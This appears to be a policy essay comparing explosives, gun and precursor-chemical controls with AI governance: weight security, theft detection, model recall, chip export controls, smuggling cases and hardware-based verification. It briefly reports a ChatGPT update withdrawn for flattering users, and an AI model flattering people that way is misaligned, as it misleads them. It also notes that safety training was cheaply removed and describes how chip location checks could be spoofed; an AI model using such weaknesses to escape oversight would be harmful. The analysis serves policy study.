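### Keeping explosives

License holders must keep explosives in a locked magazine except while someone is making, handling, using or transporting them, according to ATF. The regulations define five types of magazine. High explosives such as dynamite belong in a permanent structure or a sturdy mobile one, according to ATF's *Explosives Storage Requirements*. Each magazine must stand a minimum distance from homes, highways, passenger railways and other magazines, and the distance increases with the amount of explosives inside. These distances protect neighbors from an accident, but they also put many magazines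 in isolated places where a burglar has plenty of time to break in.

GAO's *ATF* (2005), a report by Congress's auditors, describes the security rules for storing explosives. Magazines must resist theft, and someone must check them at least every seven days for signs of a break-in or missing contents. License holders must also count their stock at least once a year. The rules don't require fences, alarms, outdoor lights or cameras. The weekly check should reveal a cut lock, but it need not include a full count, so an employee who takes a few detonators might go unnoticed for months.

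Anyone who discovers a theft or loss from their stock must report it to ATF and the local authorities within 24 hours, according to ATF's *Report Explosives Theft or Loss*. Because the 24 hours begin at discovery, the weekly check matters as much as the deadline.

State and local agencies, including police bomb squads, must follow the storage rules but don't need a license. ATF generally can't inspect an agency's storage unless the agency invites it to. In July 2004 thieves took several hundred pounds of explosives from police magazines in California, though authorities caught them and recovered the explosives. When GAO visited 18 state and local storage sites, only four had an alarm or cameras, and one of those systems was out of service.

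### Thefts, losses and the inspector general

Thefts of explosives have become rare. GAO counted 205 from January 2002 to February 2005, or more than five a month. Over ten months of 2003, the reported thefts included about 3,600 pounds of high explosives and 1,400 detonators. ATF's *2020 Explosives Incident Report* lists seven thefts in 2020 and six in 2019. The number rose to 21 in 2024, according to that year's report, and the 2025 report shows it falling back to six. These figures count incidents regardless of size, so one theft can involve a single firework or a truckload of dynamite.

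Losses are much more common than thefts. License holders usually blame poor paperwork or explosives they could not retrieve after a misfire. They later accounted for all the missing material in only 12 of the 120 thefts and losses reported in 2025, so some unexplained losses may be thefts that nobody recognized. ATF's *2016 Explosives Incident Report* states that inspectors uncovered 56% of the 551 losses from 2012 to 2016, which means the license holders' own checks had not brought those losses to ATF's attention.

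The Justice Department's inspector general has criticized ATF's part in the system several times. In *Statement of Michael D. Gulledge*, Gulledge (2005) told a House subcommittee that the FBI had flagged 1,157 explosives workers as apparently prohibited from handling explosives, but ATF had barred only 502 of them. The other 655 cases were still "pending", which let those workers keep their access. One worker was still authorized to handle explosives despite having at least three felony convictions and being back in prison. ATF inspectors also lacked training, and they most often had trouble working out how much a magazine could lawfully hold. By the time of the hearing, ATF had told the inspector general that it had acted on all the pending cases of workers the FBI had identified as prohibited.

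The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Review of ATF's Explosives Inspection Program* (2013) found that ATF had carried out at least 94% of the inspections the law required from 2006 to 2011. But ATF counted visits without checking whether the inspector had examined all of the storage, and it did not analyze the results for trends. Fewer than half of the explosives businesses that closed handed over their records. ATF had little power to make them do so, because its usual penalties affect a license that a closed business has already given up.

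The Washington Times (2018) reported that a 2018 audit found ATF's records of its own stores were so poor that explosives and ammunition could disappear without anyone at the agency knowing. Twenty-six ATF guns went missing between 2014 and 2017. Three of them went missing in shipment, and a criminal used one of those three.

### Stolen guns

Federal law doesn't require a gun shop to lock its stock in a safe at night. Dealers must report a theft within 48 hours. Private owners have no federal duty to report one, although some states require it. About half the states penalize owners who leave guns where children can get them.

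| Year | Explosives thefts | Explosives losses | Burglaries of gun dealers | Guns taken in them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 15 | 93 | 558 | 7,488 |
| 2024 | 21 | 134 | 318 | 4,389 |
| 2025 | 6 | 114 | 181 | 1,748 |

The gun figures for 2016 come from The Trace (2017), which called that year the worst since ATF began tracking these burglaries. The later figures come from NSSF (2026), which credits dealers for following the security advice it has promoted since 2017. The advice may have helped, but it was already seven years old in 2024, so it can't easily explain why the number of stolen guns fell by 60% the following year.

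The stricter storage rules probably help keep explosives thefts rarer than gun thefts, but theft rates can't separate the rules' effect from the lack of buyers. Thieves can sell a pistol far more easily than a case of blasting caps. There are about 52,000 gun dealers and pawnbrokers, and roughly one in 290 had a burglary in 2025. If 62% of explosives license holders have storage, as in 2005, about one in 930 of those with storage had a theft in 2025. With the 2024 thefts, the same calculation gives one in 160 for gun dealers and one in 270 for explosives, a much smaller difference.

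Most stolen guns are taken from private owners. Everytown, citing ATF, counts 34,339 guns stolen from licensed dealers from 2017 to 2021. Over the same years, ATF recorded more than a million guns reported stolen, about 96% of them from private owners. By contrast, the law requires nearly every lawful owner of explosives to get a license, which subjects them to inspection.

### Amnesties and buybacks

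Governments have tried amnesties and payments to bring weapons under control after people already have them. During the 30-day American amnesty of 1968, people could register their NFA weapons and keep them, without paying tax or being prosecuted for having them. Owners registered tens of thousands, but nobody knew how many unregistered weapons there had been, so nobody could calculate what share that was. The law allows further amnesties of up to 90 days each, but the government has not held another general one.

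In 1996 and 1997, Australia's governments bought back about 650,000 guns, around a fifth of those in civilian hands. Most were newly banned semi-automatic rifles and pump-action shotguns. Gun deaths fell afterwards, but researchers still disagree about how much of the fall the buyback caused.

In 2010, Andrew Leigh and Christine Neill compared Australian states and found that gun suicides fell most where people had handed in the most guns. They estimated a drop of almost 80% in gun suicides. Their estimates for homicide showed the same pattern but were much less certain. Jeanine Baker and Samara McPhedran, who had ties to shooting groups, concluded in 2007 that gun homicides were only continuing an earlier decline.

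Simon Chapman and two colleagues found in 2016 that gun deaths fell by about 3% a year before Australia's 1996 gun reforms and 5% a year after them. But suicides and homicides without guns also began to fall, so the researchers could not attribute the faster decline to the gun laws. They also counted 13 mass shootings with at least five victims killed in the 18 years up to 1996 and none in the next 20. The difference is striking, but mass shootings are rare enough for chance to matter, and Australia introduced licensing and registration rules at the same time as the buyback, so the change can't be credited to the buyback alone. The evidence for fewer suicides seems stronger than the evidence for fewer murders.

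In December 2025 a father and son killed 15 people at a Hanukkah festival at Bondi Beach in Sydney. The father legally owned six guns. New South Wales then limited most owners to four guns, and farmers and sport shooters to ten. This would have required the father to give up two guns at most. The Queenslander's *Buyback bookings* (2026) reports that up to 274,000 of the more than one million guns registered in New South Wales could be handed in. The police can write to the affected owners because the state has a registry.

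The buyback began on November 2, 2026. In the first month, owners surrendered 1,949 guns and applied to hand in another 8,946, according to Xinhua's *Almost 2,000 guns surrendered in 1st month of buyback scheme* (2026). Together, these are about 4% of the possible total. It is too early to call the buyback a failure because only six police stations accepted guns in November, and 34 more were due to start in December. Payments are also capped at A$1,000 a gun until early 2027, when a second phase will pay up to A$10,000 for more valuable guns. Only two of Australia's eight states and territories, New South Wales and the Australian Capital Territory, have joined the national scheme. The Australian Capital Territory has 23,000 guns, according to CNA's *Australia's capital to join gun buyback in response to Bondi Beach attack* (2026).

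The state's police minister, Yasmin Catley, said on the radio that none of the surrendered guns would have been used in crime, and the host asked what the point was (Perez, 2026, *None of them*). Catley has argued elsewhere that fewer guns in homes means fewer for criminals to get hold of. American theft figures support that concern, since most stolen guns are taken from private owners. But a scheme that pays law-abiding owners for their surplus guns can reduce crime only slowly.

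### RAND's security levels for model weights

No American law sets rules for AI developers as specific as the magazine rules. The closest thing to a common standard is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from bribing an employee to breaking into the building, and describes five security levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a company at that level could probably stop.

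| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | A criminal gang or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | A routine operation by a leading spy agency | A hundred people, a year, up to $10 million |
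| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the best spy agencies | A thousand people, several years, up to $1 billion |

For SL3, RAND recommends, among other measures, keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems and letting fewer people access them. It judged that no company could yet achieve SL5 and that doing so would probably require help from national security agencies.

The leading developers don't say clearly which of RAND's security levels they meet. In May 2025 Anthropic adopted a security standard meant to stop criminal groups and most other non-state attackers. It did not promise to stop the most capable governments, or insiders with standing access to the systems that run its models. Apart from the exclusion of those insiders, the standard is close to SL3. When Anthropic revised its safety policy in February 2026, it cited RAND's assessment of SL5 as an example of protection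 that one company might be unable to achieve alone. Google DeepMind uses RAND's scale to recommend a level for each dangerous ability, such as SL2 for a model that gives serious help with cyberattacks and SL4 for one that could automate AI research. Recommending a level doesn't mean that Google meets it. OpenAI's safety framework describes security controls without using RAND's scale.

An outsider can't tell from these documents which level any of the three companies meets. The companies have a good reason to withhold the details, which would help attackers. Explosives companies don't publish the layout of their magazines either, but they must show the magazines to ATF inspectors. A government could inspect AI developers in the same way. To avoid ATF's mistakes, it would need inspectors who understand the systems and a rule that employees awaiting clearance can't access the weights.

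### Detecting a theft when nothing is missing

The weekly check and the yearly count can reveal a theft of explosives because the stolen explosives are missing. A thief can copy model weights and leave the original files in place, so an AI company would not detect the theft by counting its files, even if it did so every hour.

The company has to watch for copying instead. It can log everyone who opens the files, require two people to approve unusual access, and look for large amounts of data leaving its network. Anthropic's 2025 standard limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. This limit relies on the weights being much larger than the answers customers receive.

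A company that limits outgoing data to a little more than its customers need gains time to notice a theft of its model's weights. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, and the service writes a million word fragments a second for all its customers combined. At about four bytes each, that is four megabytes a second. A thief who used as much bandwidth as all the customers together would need almost three days to get the weights out. A thief who kept to 1% of that to avoid attention would need more than nine months. The limit doesn't stop an employee from walking out with a hard drive, so the company still needs locks, searches and background checks.

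Logs help only if someone reads them. Linwei Ding, an engineer at Google, began copying confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centers in May 2022. Google found out in December 2023, after Ding had taken more than a thousand. The files were documents, not model weights, but Google still had the originals, as it would if someone had copied weights.

Sometimes the first sign of a theft is the appearance of the stolen copy. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a strong language model under an unfamiliar name. Mistral's chief executive soon confirmed that it was an older Mistral model leaked by an employee of an early customer, but the company could not undo the leak.

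The duty to report stolen weights is also weaker than for explosives. Someone who loses a single stick of dynamite must report it within 24 hours, whether or not anybody gets hurt. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report a theft of weights only if it leads to death or injury, and they generally have 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Signatories to the European Union's voluntary code of practice for AI developers agree to report a serious security breach, including a theft of weights, within five days. A rule like the one for explosives would burden few AI companies, because few have weights worth stealing. It would also give the government a chance to warn hospitals and utilities before the thief used the model.

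### Recalling a model

A company can withdraw a hosted model in minutes, as Anthropic did with two models in June 2026. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update four days after releasing it; the update had made ChatGPT flatter users to a worrying degree. Withdrawing a model may harm customers who built products on it, but the company can be sure they no longer have access. It also knows which cloud companies hold copies of the weights and can require them to delete the files.

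A developer that has published its weights can do none of this. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), from the Commerce Department agency NTIA, says that such developers "cannot rescind access to the weights or perform moderation on model usage". They can remove the files from popular sites, which would have some effect. The agency notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centers, whose operators can be sent takedown requests. A takedown would therefore work better against a company running a banned model for thousands of customers than against one person with a few rented chips.

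Even a cooperative owner could not prove compliance with a recall, because someone who hands in a hard drive may have kept another copy. Paying people to delete a model would be counterproductive, because anyone with a copy could make ten more and collect a payment for each. An amnesty might work slightly better after a theft of closed weights. People who came forward could say where they got the files, which would help investigators find the leak, though it would not show how many copies remained.

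A developer can dependably recall a model only before publishing it. NTIA describes staged release, in which a developer first gives access to a few vetted researchers, then waits weeks or months for problems to appear before widening access. The developer can still stop at each stage unless someone leaks the files, and the LLaMA leak shows how easily that can happen.

### Whether old open models become harmless

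Supporters of open models can reply that recall matters less than it seems, because a published model stays the same while defenses and the best closed models improve. An Astral Codex Ten essay argues similarly that, as long as the closed models remain under control, defenders can use their head start of about six months to prepare and will probably keep the advantage afterwards.

The six-month gap is the essay's own estimate. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, put the gap at about a year in late 2024. In October 2025, using a broader index of abilities, it found an average gap of about three months. Because the methods differ, the gap may not have shrunk that much. The gap for hacking or biology could also be larger or smaller than the average.

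The difference between these estimates matters for organizations that are slow to install fixes. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in common medical software, the maker fixes it, and a hospital takes nine months to install the fix. If open models trail by a year, the hospital installs the fix before anyone can find the flaw with an open model. A six-month lag leaves the hospital exposed for three months, and a three-month lag leaves it exposed for six. A company that installs fixes within two months is safe in all three cases.

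The reply is partly right about hacking, because a model becomes less useful to criminals once everyone has fixed the flaws it can find. But plenty of old equipment never gets the fixes, and criminals can also download newer open models for free, so the risk falls little when they stop using the old one.

The reply is weaker for biology, because nobody can patch human vulnerabilities in a few months. If a model gives useful help with a dangerous virus, that help stays useful until there is a vaccine or the necessary materials are much harder to get. Astral Codex Ten argues that there is less reason to worry because most bioterrorists are incompetent, and the median number of deaths in the attacks Wikipedia lists is zero. The essay predicts that AI will make such attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would frighten governments into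 a ban in time. It acknowledges that attacks are so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that there might be no small attack in between. The ban would also have to come before anyone published the far more dangerous model, because published files cannot be recalled.

The gap between closed and open models is more useful as a warning. NTIA worried that evidence of a serious danger might arrive only after a model with the dangerous ability existed, and it recommended that the government keep measuring how far open models trail closed ones. If a test shows that a closed model has such an ability, officials have until open models catch up to decide whether to allow the release of weights that match it. Estimates so far put that time between three months and a year. By comparison, the Commerce Department's rule on customer checks for cloud providers has been a draft for almost three years.

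## Controls on explosive ingredients and on AI chips

Someone who can't get a permit for dynamite may try to make an explosive from ordinary chemicals, known as precursors. Farmers, cleaners and hairdressers use large amounts of these chemicals, and a small purchase is almost no evidence of what the buyer plans to do. In AI, chips are the closest match to precursors. Most buyers have a lawful use for them, buying a few is ordinary, and governments worry mainly about large quantities reaching people who might misuse them.

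### European rules on precursors

The main European law on explosive ingredients is *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019), which has applied since February 2021. It bars members of the public from buying or possessing certain chemicals above a set concentration, so shops can still sell weaker products. Member states may license individuals to buy stronger versions of some of these chemicals, up to a second limit, but need not. States that do must first screen applicants, including for a criminal record, according to EUbusiness. The regulation also added two chemicals to the restricted list, one of them the fertilizer ammonium nitrate.

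Businesses can still buy the stronger versions. The seller has to ask for identification, the nature of the business and the intended use, and keep the answers for 18 months. A part-time farmer with very little land can qualify as a professional buyer.

Sellers and online marketplaces must report a suspicious purchase, or an attempted one, within 24 hours. Warning signs include a customer who is vague about the intended use, wants an unusual quantity, refuses to show identification or insists on paying a large sum in cash. The same deadline applies to thefts and significant disappearances. Each country must have a contact point that takes reports around the clock.

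Terrorists used homemade explosives in Paris in 2015, Brussels in 2016, Manchester and London in 2017 and Lyon in 2019, according to a European Commission report on EU Monitor. The Commission concluded in 2018 that an earlier version of the EU's rules on explosive ingredients had reduced the supply of these chemicals to the public and led to more reports of suspicious purchases. But many sellers didn't know their duties, online sales were hard to police, and a buyer who faced a ban in one country might need only a license, or a signature in a register, in another. The 2019 regulation dropped the register option and gave online marketplaces their own duties. It remains in force, and EU Monitor's *Regulation 2019/1148* (2019) lists February 2, 2026 as the deadline for the Commission to evaluate it.

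None of this shows how many attacks the rules prevented. Bombings are rare, police work changed over the same years, and some terrorists turned to knives and vehicles.

In Great Britain, a member of the public needs a license from the Home Office, the interior ministry, to buy or keep the restricted chemicals. Applicants must give a reason for wanting a chemical, as applicants for a British rifle certificate do, and explain how they will store it. The Home Office also checks their background. The license lasts up to three years, and the buyer shows it with photo identification at each sale. The license requirement doesn't stop someone from buying chemicals through another person's account. The Manchester bombers made straw purchases by having relatives and acquaintances order chemicals online for them.

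### Breivik's farm

On July 22, 2011, Anders Behring Breivik killed eight people with a fertilizer bomb in Oslo and then 69 more in an attack on a youth camp on the island of Utøya. He had registered a farming business in 2009 and rented a farm in the spring of 2011. A farm supplier then delivered several tons of fertilizer, which was a normal order for a customer with a farm.

The 22 July Commission, Norway's official inquiry, found that the authorities had received one tip about Breivik. In December 2010, customs officials gave the Police Security Service a list of Norwegians who had bought from a chemical seller in Poland. The list came from Global Shield, an international customs operation that tracked precursors. Breivik was on it because of a purchase of about 120 kroner, roughly $20. The security service did not follow up on the tip. The inquiry concluded that with better methods the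 service could have become aware of Breivik before the attack, but did not find that the service could and should have prevented it.

An officer might understandably set aside a $20 purchase. Suppose shops in a country make a million sales of watched chemicals a year, ten of them to people planning attacks. If sellers report half of the dangerous sales and one in a thousand of the innocent ones, police will get about 1,000 reports, of which five will be about people planning attacks. Police could check 1,000 reports, but an officer could spend months on them without finding anything. The Norwegian tip would have been much more useful if someone had compared it with the new farm business and the fertilizer order.

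### The unfinished American rules

In the fall of 1994, Terry Nichols twice bought forty bags of ammonium nitrate from a Kansas farm cooperative under a false name. The cooperative had no duty to ask who he was. The following April, Timothy McVeigh used a bomb made with ammonium nitrate fertilizer to kill 168 people at a federal building in Oklahoma City.

Congress did not pass a law on ammonium nitrate sales until December 2007. The law required the Department of Homeland Security to register buyers and sellers, check them against the terrorist watchlist and make sellers keep records. The department had a year to issue final rules. It published a proposal in 2011 but has never finalized it, so the registration system does not exist.

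A second program, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, covered places that held dangerous chemicals, including precursors. The roughly 3,200 facilities that the department considered high-risk had to adopt security plans and have staff checked against the watchlist. But the program relied on facilities to report their own chemicals. A fertilizer depot in West, Texas, that exploded in 2013 and killed 15 people had never reported its stock. Congress let the program's authority expire on July 28, 2023, and the department has since had to rely on voluntary cooperation.

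Voluntary reports sometimes work. In 2011 a chemical supplier in North Carolina told the FBI about an odd order from a student in Texas, and a freight company also alerted the police. A jury convicted the student, Khalid Aldawsari, of attempting to use a weapon of mass destruction. But the case depended on two companies paying attention. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, noted in 2018 that American controls on precursors were weakest in retail and online sales.

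### How people get around quantity controls

People who want restricted chemicals and people who want restricted chips have used much the same methods.

| Method | Explosive ingredients | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Front company | A farm business with little farming | A real-estate company with no completed deals |
| Split orders | Small purchases from several shops | Rentals from several unconnected data centers |
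| Substitutes | A different chemical | Gaming chips, or more chips of an older type |
| Foreign sellers | A supplier in a country with looser rules | Buyers in Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand |

Afghanistan is the clearest case of substitution. After the government banned ammonium nitrate fertilizer in 2010, bomb makers kept getting it from Pakistan and later turned largely to another chemical. Substitutes for the best AI chips are usually worse, because slower chips use more power and are harder to connect in large numbers. A ban on the best chips therefore still puts buyers at a disadvantage.

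### Smuggled servers

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for tracking chips, points out that these controls cover the sale but do not track where a chip ends up. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security loosened the controls for chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption that the bureau would refuse licenses to sell these chips to China with case-by-case review. More powerful chips remain restricted.

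In October 2026 federal agents arrested Greg Lui, owner of the California computer company EarthMade, on a charge of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China with false paperwork and shipments through third countries (Department of Justice, *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million*, 2026). EarthMade allegedly received more than $176 million from two Malaysia-based shipping companies in ten months of 2024 (Kovar, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*, 2026). One order was for 27 servers at about $7.6 million. The shipments also included gaming chips.

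In the Florida case, announced in the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors charged four people over Nvidia chips sent to China. The listed buyer was Janford Realtor, a company that had never completed a real-estate deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). In a Houston case involving at least $160 million worth of chips, warehouse workers allegedly replaced Nvidia's markings with the label of a nonexistent brand.

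The most elaborate alleged scheme involved people connected to Super Micro, a large American server maker. Prosecutors charged three men in March 2026, including a co-founder, Wally Liaw. The company's compliance team had recorded 2,107 servers at a buyer in Southeast Asia. According to the indictment, the inspectors had seen dummies, and the real servers were already in China. A serial number on a sticker is not enough to identify a chip. Before a visit by the Commerce Department, a broker named Willy Sun and others allegedly used a hair dryer to move serial-number stickers from one machine to another. Sun pleaded guilty in November. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the third man remains at large.

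The number of chips smuggled is uncertain. *5G CATS* cites an estimate of $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips smuggled in three months of 2025. At the price in EarthMade's order, about $281,000 a server, $1 billion would buy about 3,550 servers, or 28,000 chips if each server holds eight. The true number could be much higher or lower, because prices vary between chips and smugglers charge extra.

### Megaspeed and Huang's testimony

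On December 3, 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee. He acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, according to *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026). In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. He also described Fleet Intelligence, new software for detecting smuggling, and added that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

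Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026), an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, lists the warning signs. In November 2023, Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider four days after its ownership moved to a newly created Singapore company. It had no customers and no experience running data centers, and it ended the year with $5.7 million in cash. It then raised billions of dollars, with the Chinese company Alibaba as its main customer, and bought billions of dollars' worth of chips. Sellers didn't need a license because Megaspeed was formally a Singaporean company.

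Breivik's farm had fields that could plausibly need fertilizer, and a fertilizer supplier can hardly audit every small farm. But a company that sells billions of dollars' worth of chips has the resources to ask how a firm with almost no money or staff will use them. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed kept getting chips from Nvidia's other customers. Huang told senators that Nvidia could not be held accountable for its customers' sales.

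The law partly supports that position. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that Nvidia and the server makers are not liable for resales unless they have "knowledge" that a reseller intends to divert the chips. But warning signs create a duty to ask questions, and a company may not deliberately avoid learning the answers. It is up to investigators to determine whether Nvidia met that standard with Megaspeed.

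A rule modeled on precursor law would require chip sellers to report a suspicious order to BIS within 24 hours, even if they refused it. At present, a refused buyer can try another distributor. BIS would get far fewer reports than police get about chemicals, because few companies order a thousand servers.

### Chips that stay abroad

A Chinese company that can rent AI chips in Malaysia doesn't need to smuggle them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed this with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026. The rule is meant to keep companies from getting around the export controls "through remote computing arrangements" (BIS, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026).

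An exporter now needs a license to send advanced chips anywhere if it knows they will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to companies whose headquarters or parent company is in China or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner changes how they are used. Data centers that served such customers before the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Separately, exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a license unless the buyer is headquartered in the United States.

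The rule defines "significant" as more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance. BIS calculates this for each chip by multiplying its peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100 does about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800. The threshold is about 760 H100s, or 95 servers with eight chips each. The rule combines the totals of data centers that are networked to work as one, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing a training run among its own linked sites.

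A Chinese company could still rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected providers. This would work poorly for training one large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but it would work well for answering customers' questions. The rule also depends on what the exporter knows. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that companies have to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners, but front companies are set up to hide those owners.

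McGuire welcomes the rule but points out that the controls still do not prohibit sales to Chinese firms inside the United States. One such firm, Aivres, is an affiliate of a blacklisted Chinese server maker and was a main supplier to Megaspeed.

The same rule formally removed BIS's only general control on model weights, which was left over from the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule. BIS has meanwhile tightened its control of chips.

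### What a chip control can reach

Whether this emphasis on chips makes sense depends on what people want them for. A chip that does 4 × 10^14 useful floating-point operations (FLOP) a second does about 3.5 × 10^21 in 100 days. Training a model with 10^26 FLOP in that time would take about 29,000 chips. They would draw about 40 megawatts, roughly as much as 30,000 American homes, and at EarthMade's price the servers would cost around $1 billion. A project that size is hard to hide from a chip maker, a power company or a satellite.

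A single server with eight of the same chips would need almost 1,000 years for that training run, but it can run and fine-tune many finished models. For example, fine-tuning a model with 500 billion parameters on 10 million tokens takes 6 × 500 billion × 10 million, or 3 × 10^19 FLOP. The server could do this in under three hours if it used a method that fits in its memory.

| Activity | Chips | Time | Can a chip control reach it? |
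|---|---|---|---|
| Training with 10^26 FLOP | 29,000 | 100 days | Yes |
| Training with 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP | 760 | 100 days | Barely, since this is BIS's threshold |
| Serving a popular model to the public | Often thousands | Continuous | Yes, at that scale |
| Running a finished model for a small group | 8 | As needed | No |
| Fine-tuning a finished model | 8 | A few hours | No |

Controls on AI chips can restrict large-scale training and service, but they can't stop someone from downloading a finished model and using or altering it on one server. Similarly, a limit on buying fertilizer by the ton doesn't stop someone from buying a bag for the garden. The gap is more serious for AI because one server may be all that a criminal needs, while one bag of fertilizer can't do much harm.

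The comparison with precursors also fails because a bomb maker needs new ingredients for every bomb, while a developer needs the 29,000 chips only once. A control on ingredients applies each time someone makes a bomb, but if a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody else has to train it. A chip control therefore has to work before the training run, or at least before the release.

The control would also become less effective as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved every year, the 29,000-chip run would need about 3,600 chips after three years and would drop below BIS's threshold after a little more than five. The halving rate is only an assumption, but any steady improvement would eventually bring the run below the threshold. Until then, the control would delay development, most of all at the frontier, where the newest dangers should appear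 first.

### Checking where chips are

Sales records don't show where a chip ended up, so Avellar and Grunewald compare ways to check. The methods they rate highest include sending inspectors, requiring owners to return randomly chosen chips, and measuring how quickly a chip responds to a signal.

The last method relies on the speed of light. A signal in an optical fiber travels about 200 kilometers in a millisecond. If a trusted server in Singapore sends a chip a challenge and gets the answer 4 milliseconds later, the chip can be no more than 400 kilometers away. A chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer through fiber. Each advanced chip contains a secret cryptographic key, so another device can't easily answer in its place. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the chips' software would cost under $1 million and the servers $2.5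 million to $12.5 million a year, which is trivial for Nvidia.

A smuggler can delay a chip's reply to make the chip seem farther away, which would leave its location in doubt. Making it seem closer is harder. But ordinary internet connections are much slower than a direct fiber, so a tester has to allow some extra time, and a smuggler with a fast private line could use that allowance to make a distant chip seem closer. Someone could also take over one of the trusted servers. The check works only after someone installs the chip and connects it, so it can't track a crate shipped from a warehouse in Singapore.

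Nvidia introduced its fleet-monitoring software as opt-in, which makes it of little use against smugglers, although an honest data center could use it to prove that it still has its chips. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that location tracking should always be on and that chips should not work unless their location is verified. The Chip Security Act, which a House committee approved unanimously in March 2026, would require location checks on exported chips but does not specify the method.

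Under the random-return method, BIS would pick serial numbers from a registry and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or trade office. A chip already in China would probably arrive late or not at all. Removing a few chips wouldn't disrupt data centers much, since they already replace chips that fail. In one study of Nvidia chips, about nine in every 2,000 failed each year. Embassy staff would need training to spot swapped serial numbers, as the hair dryer example shows. Inspectors have the same problem, and Avellar and Grunewald want them to test that machines run.

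BIS has few people to do this work. The administration requested $450 million for it for fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald don't think that would close the gap even if Congress agreed. They suggest using private auditors, though no system exists yet for BIS to accredit them. They also note that international nuclear inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons program before 1991, partly because they concentrated on the sites Iraq had declared. Similarly, checking 2,107 servers at a known address is useful but won't reveal an undeclared warehouse.

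A more basic limit is that location checks don't detect remote use. A chip in Malaysia will pass every check even if a Chinese company is using it remotely. Detecting this requires knowing who is using the chip or what it is doing.

*The Closing Window* proposes limiting small buyers' direct purchases and steering them to remote cloud services, which would make this easier by keeping most chips in a few large data centers. This is similar to having farmers hire a contractor to spread fertilizer instead of storing it themselves. However, it would make buyers less independent. Only 39 countries have public cloud regions, and 30 of those have the chips needed for AI, according to research cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026).

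### Rules built into the chip

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, thinks governments are wrong to try to restrict open-weight models and should instead put controls in the hardware that runs them, since the weights will spread regardless. Gomes argues that restricting the models pushes people toward smuggled chips, foreign providers and private machines that nobody monitors, and makes poorer countries depend on a few foreign companies.

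The main proposal is FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. A second processor, enclosed with the AI chip in a tamper-proof case, would monitor the instructions and data going in and out. It could certify, for example, that a training run stayed under a certain number of FLOP, without revealing anything else about the model. Chip owners, a government or a group of governments could set the rules and update them later.

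Gomes suggests starting with three rules:

- Chips would keep a signed record of every training run above a threshold well below the frontier.
- The most capable models would run only on approved hardware, in a way that prevents unauthorized copies.
- Chips would check in with an overseer periodically, and one that missed its check-in would lose some of its abilities but not shut down.

The second rule is the most ambitious, because it would make a file like a gun in one respect, that only authorized holders have a working one. This could work for a closed model that its developer had locked to such chips from the start, but it would fail for a published model as long as people had any older chips to run it on. Gomes accepts that old chips would stay in use for years, and compares the change to phasing out leaded gasoline, when governments set rules for new production and waited for the old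 cars to wear out. But unlike an old car, a published model can be copied, and the copies could run on every ungoverned chip that remains.

The first rule would be hard to apply to fine-tuning. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers undid a model's safety training for less than $0.20. A chip that recorded only large training runs would miss such changes, just as the legal compute thresholds do. If it also recorded small runs, it would produce many reports of students and hospitals adapting models for ordinary purposes, and counting operations wouldn't show which changes were dangerous.

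Engineers have doubts about the timetable as well. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware mechanisms by how close they are to working. Some are available now, such as using cloud companies' billing records or measuring a data center's power use. The ones a treaty between rivals would need most, including tamper-resistant counters for a chip's operations and proof of what a training run involved, are the least developed. Nvidia's H100 already counts its operations, but the counters are meant for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through its software.

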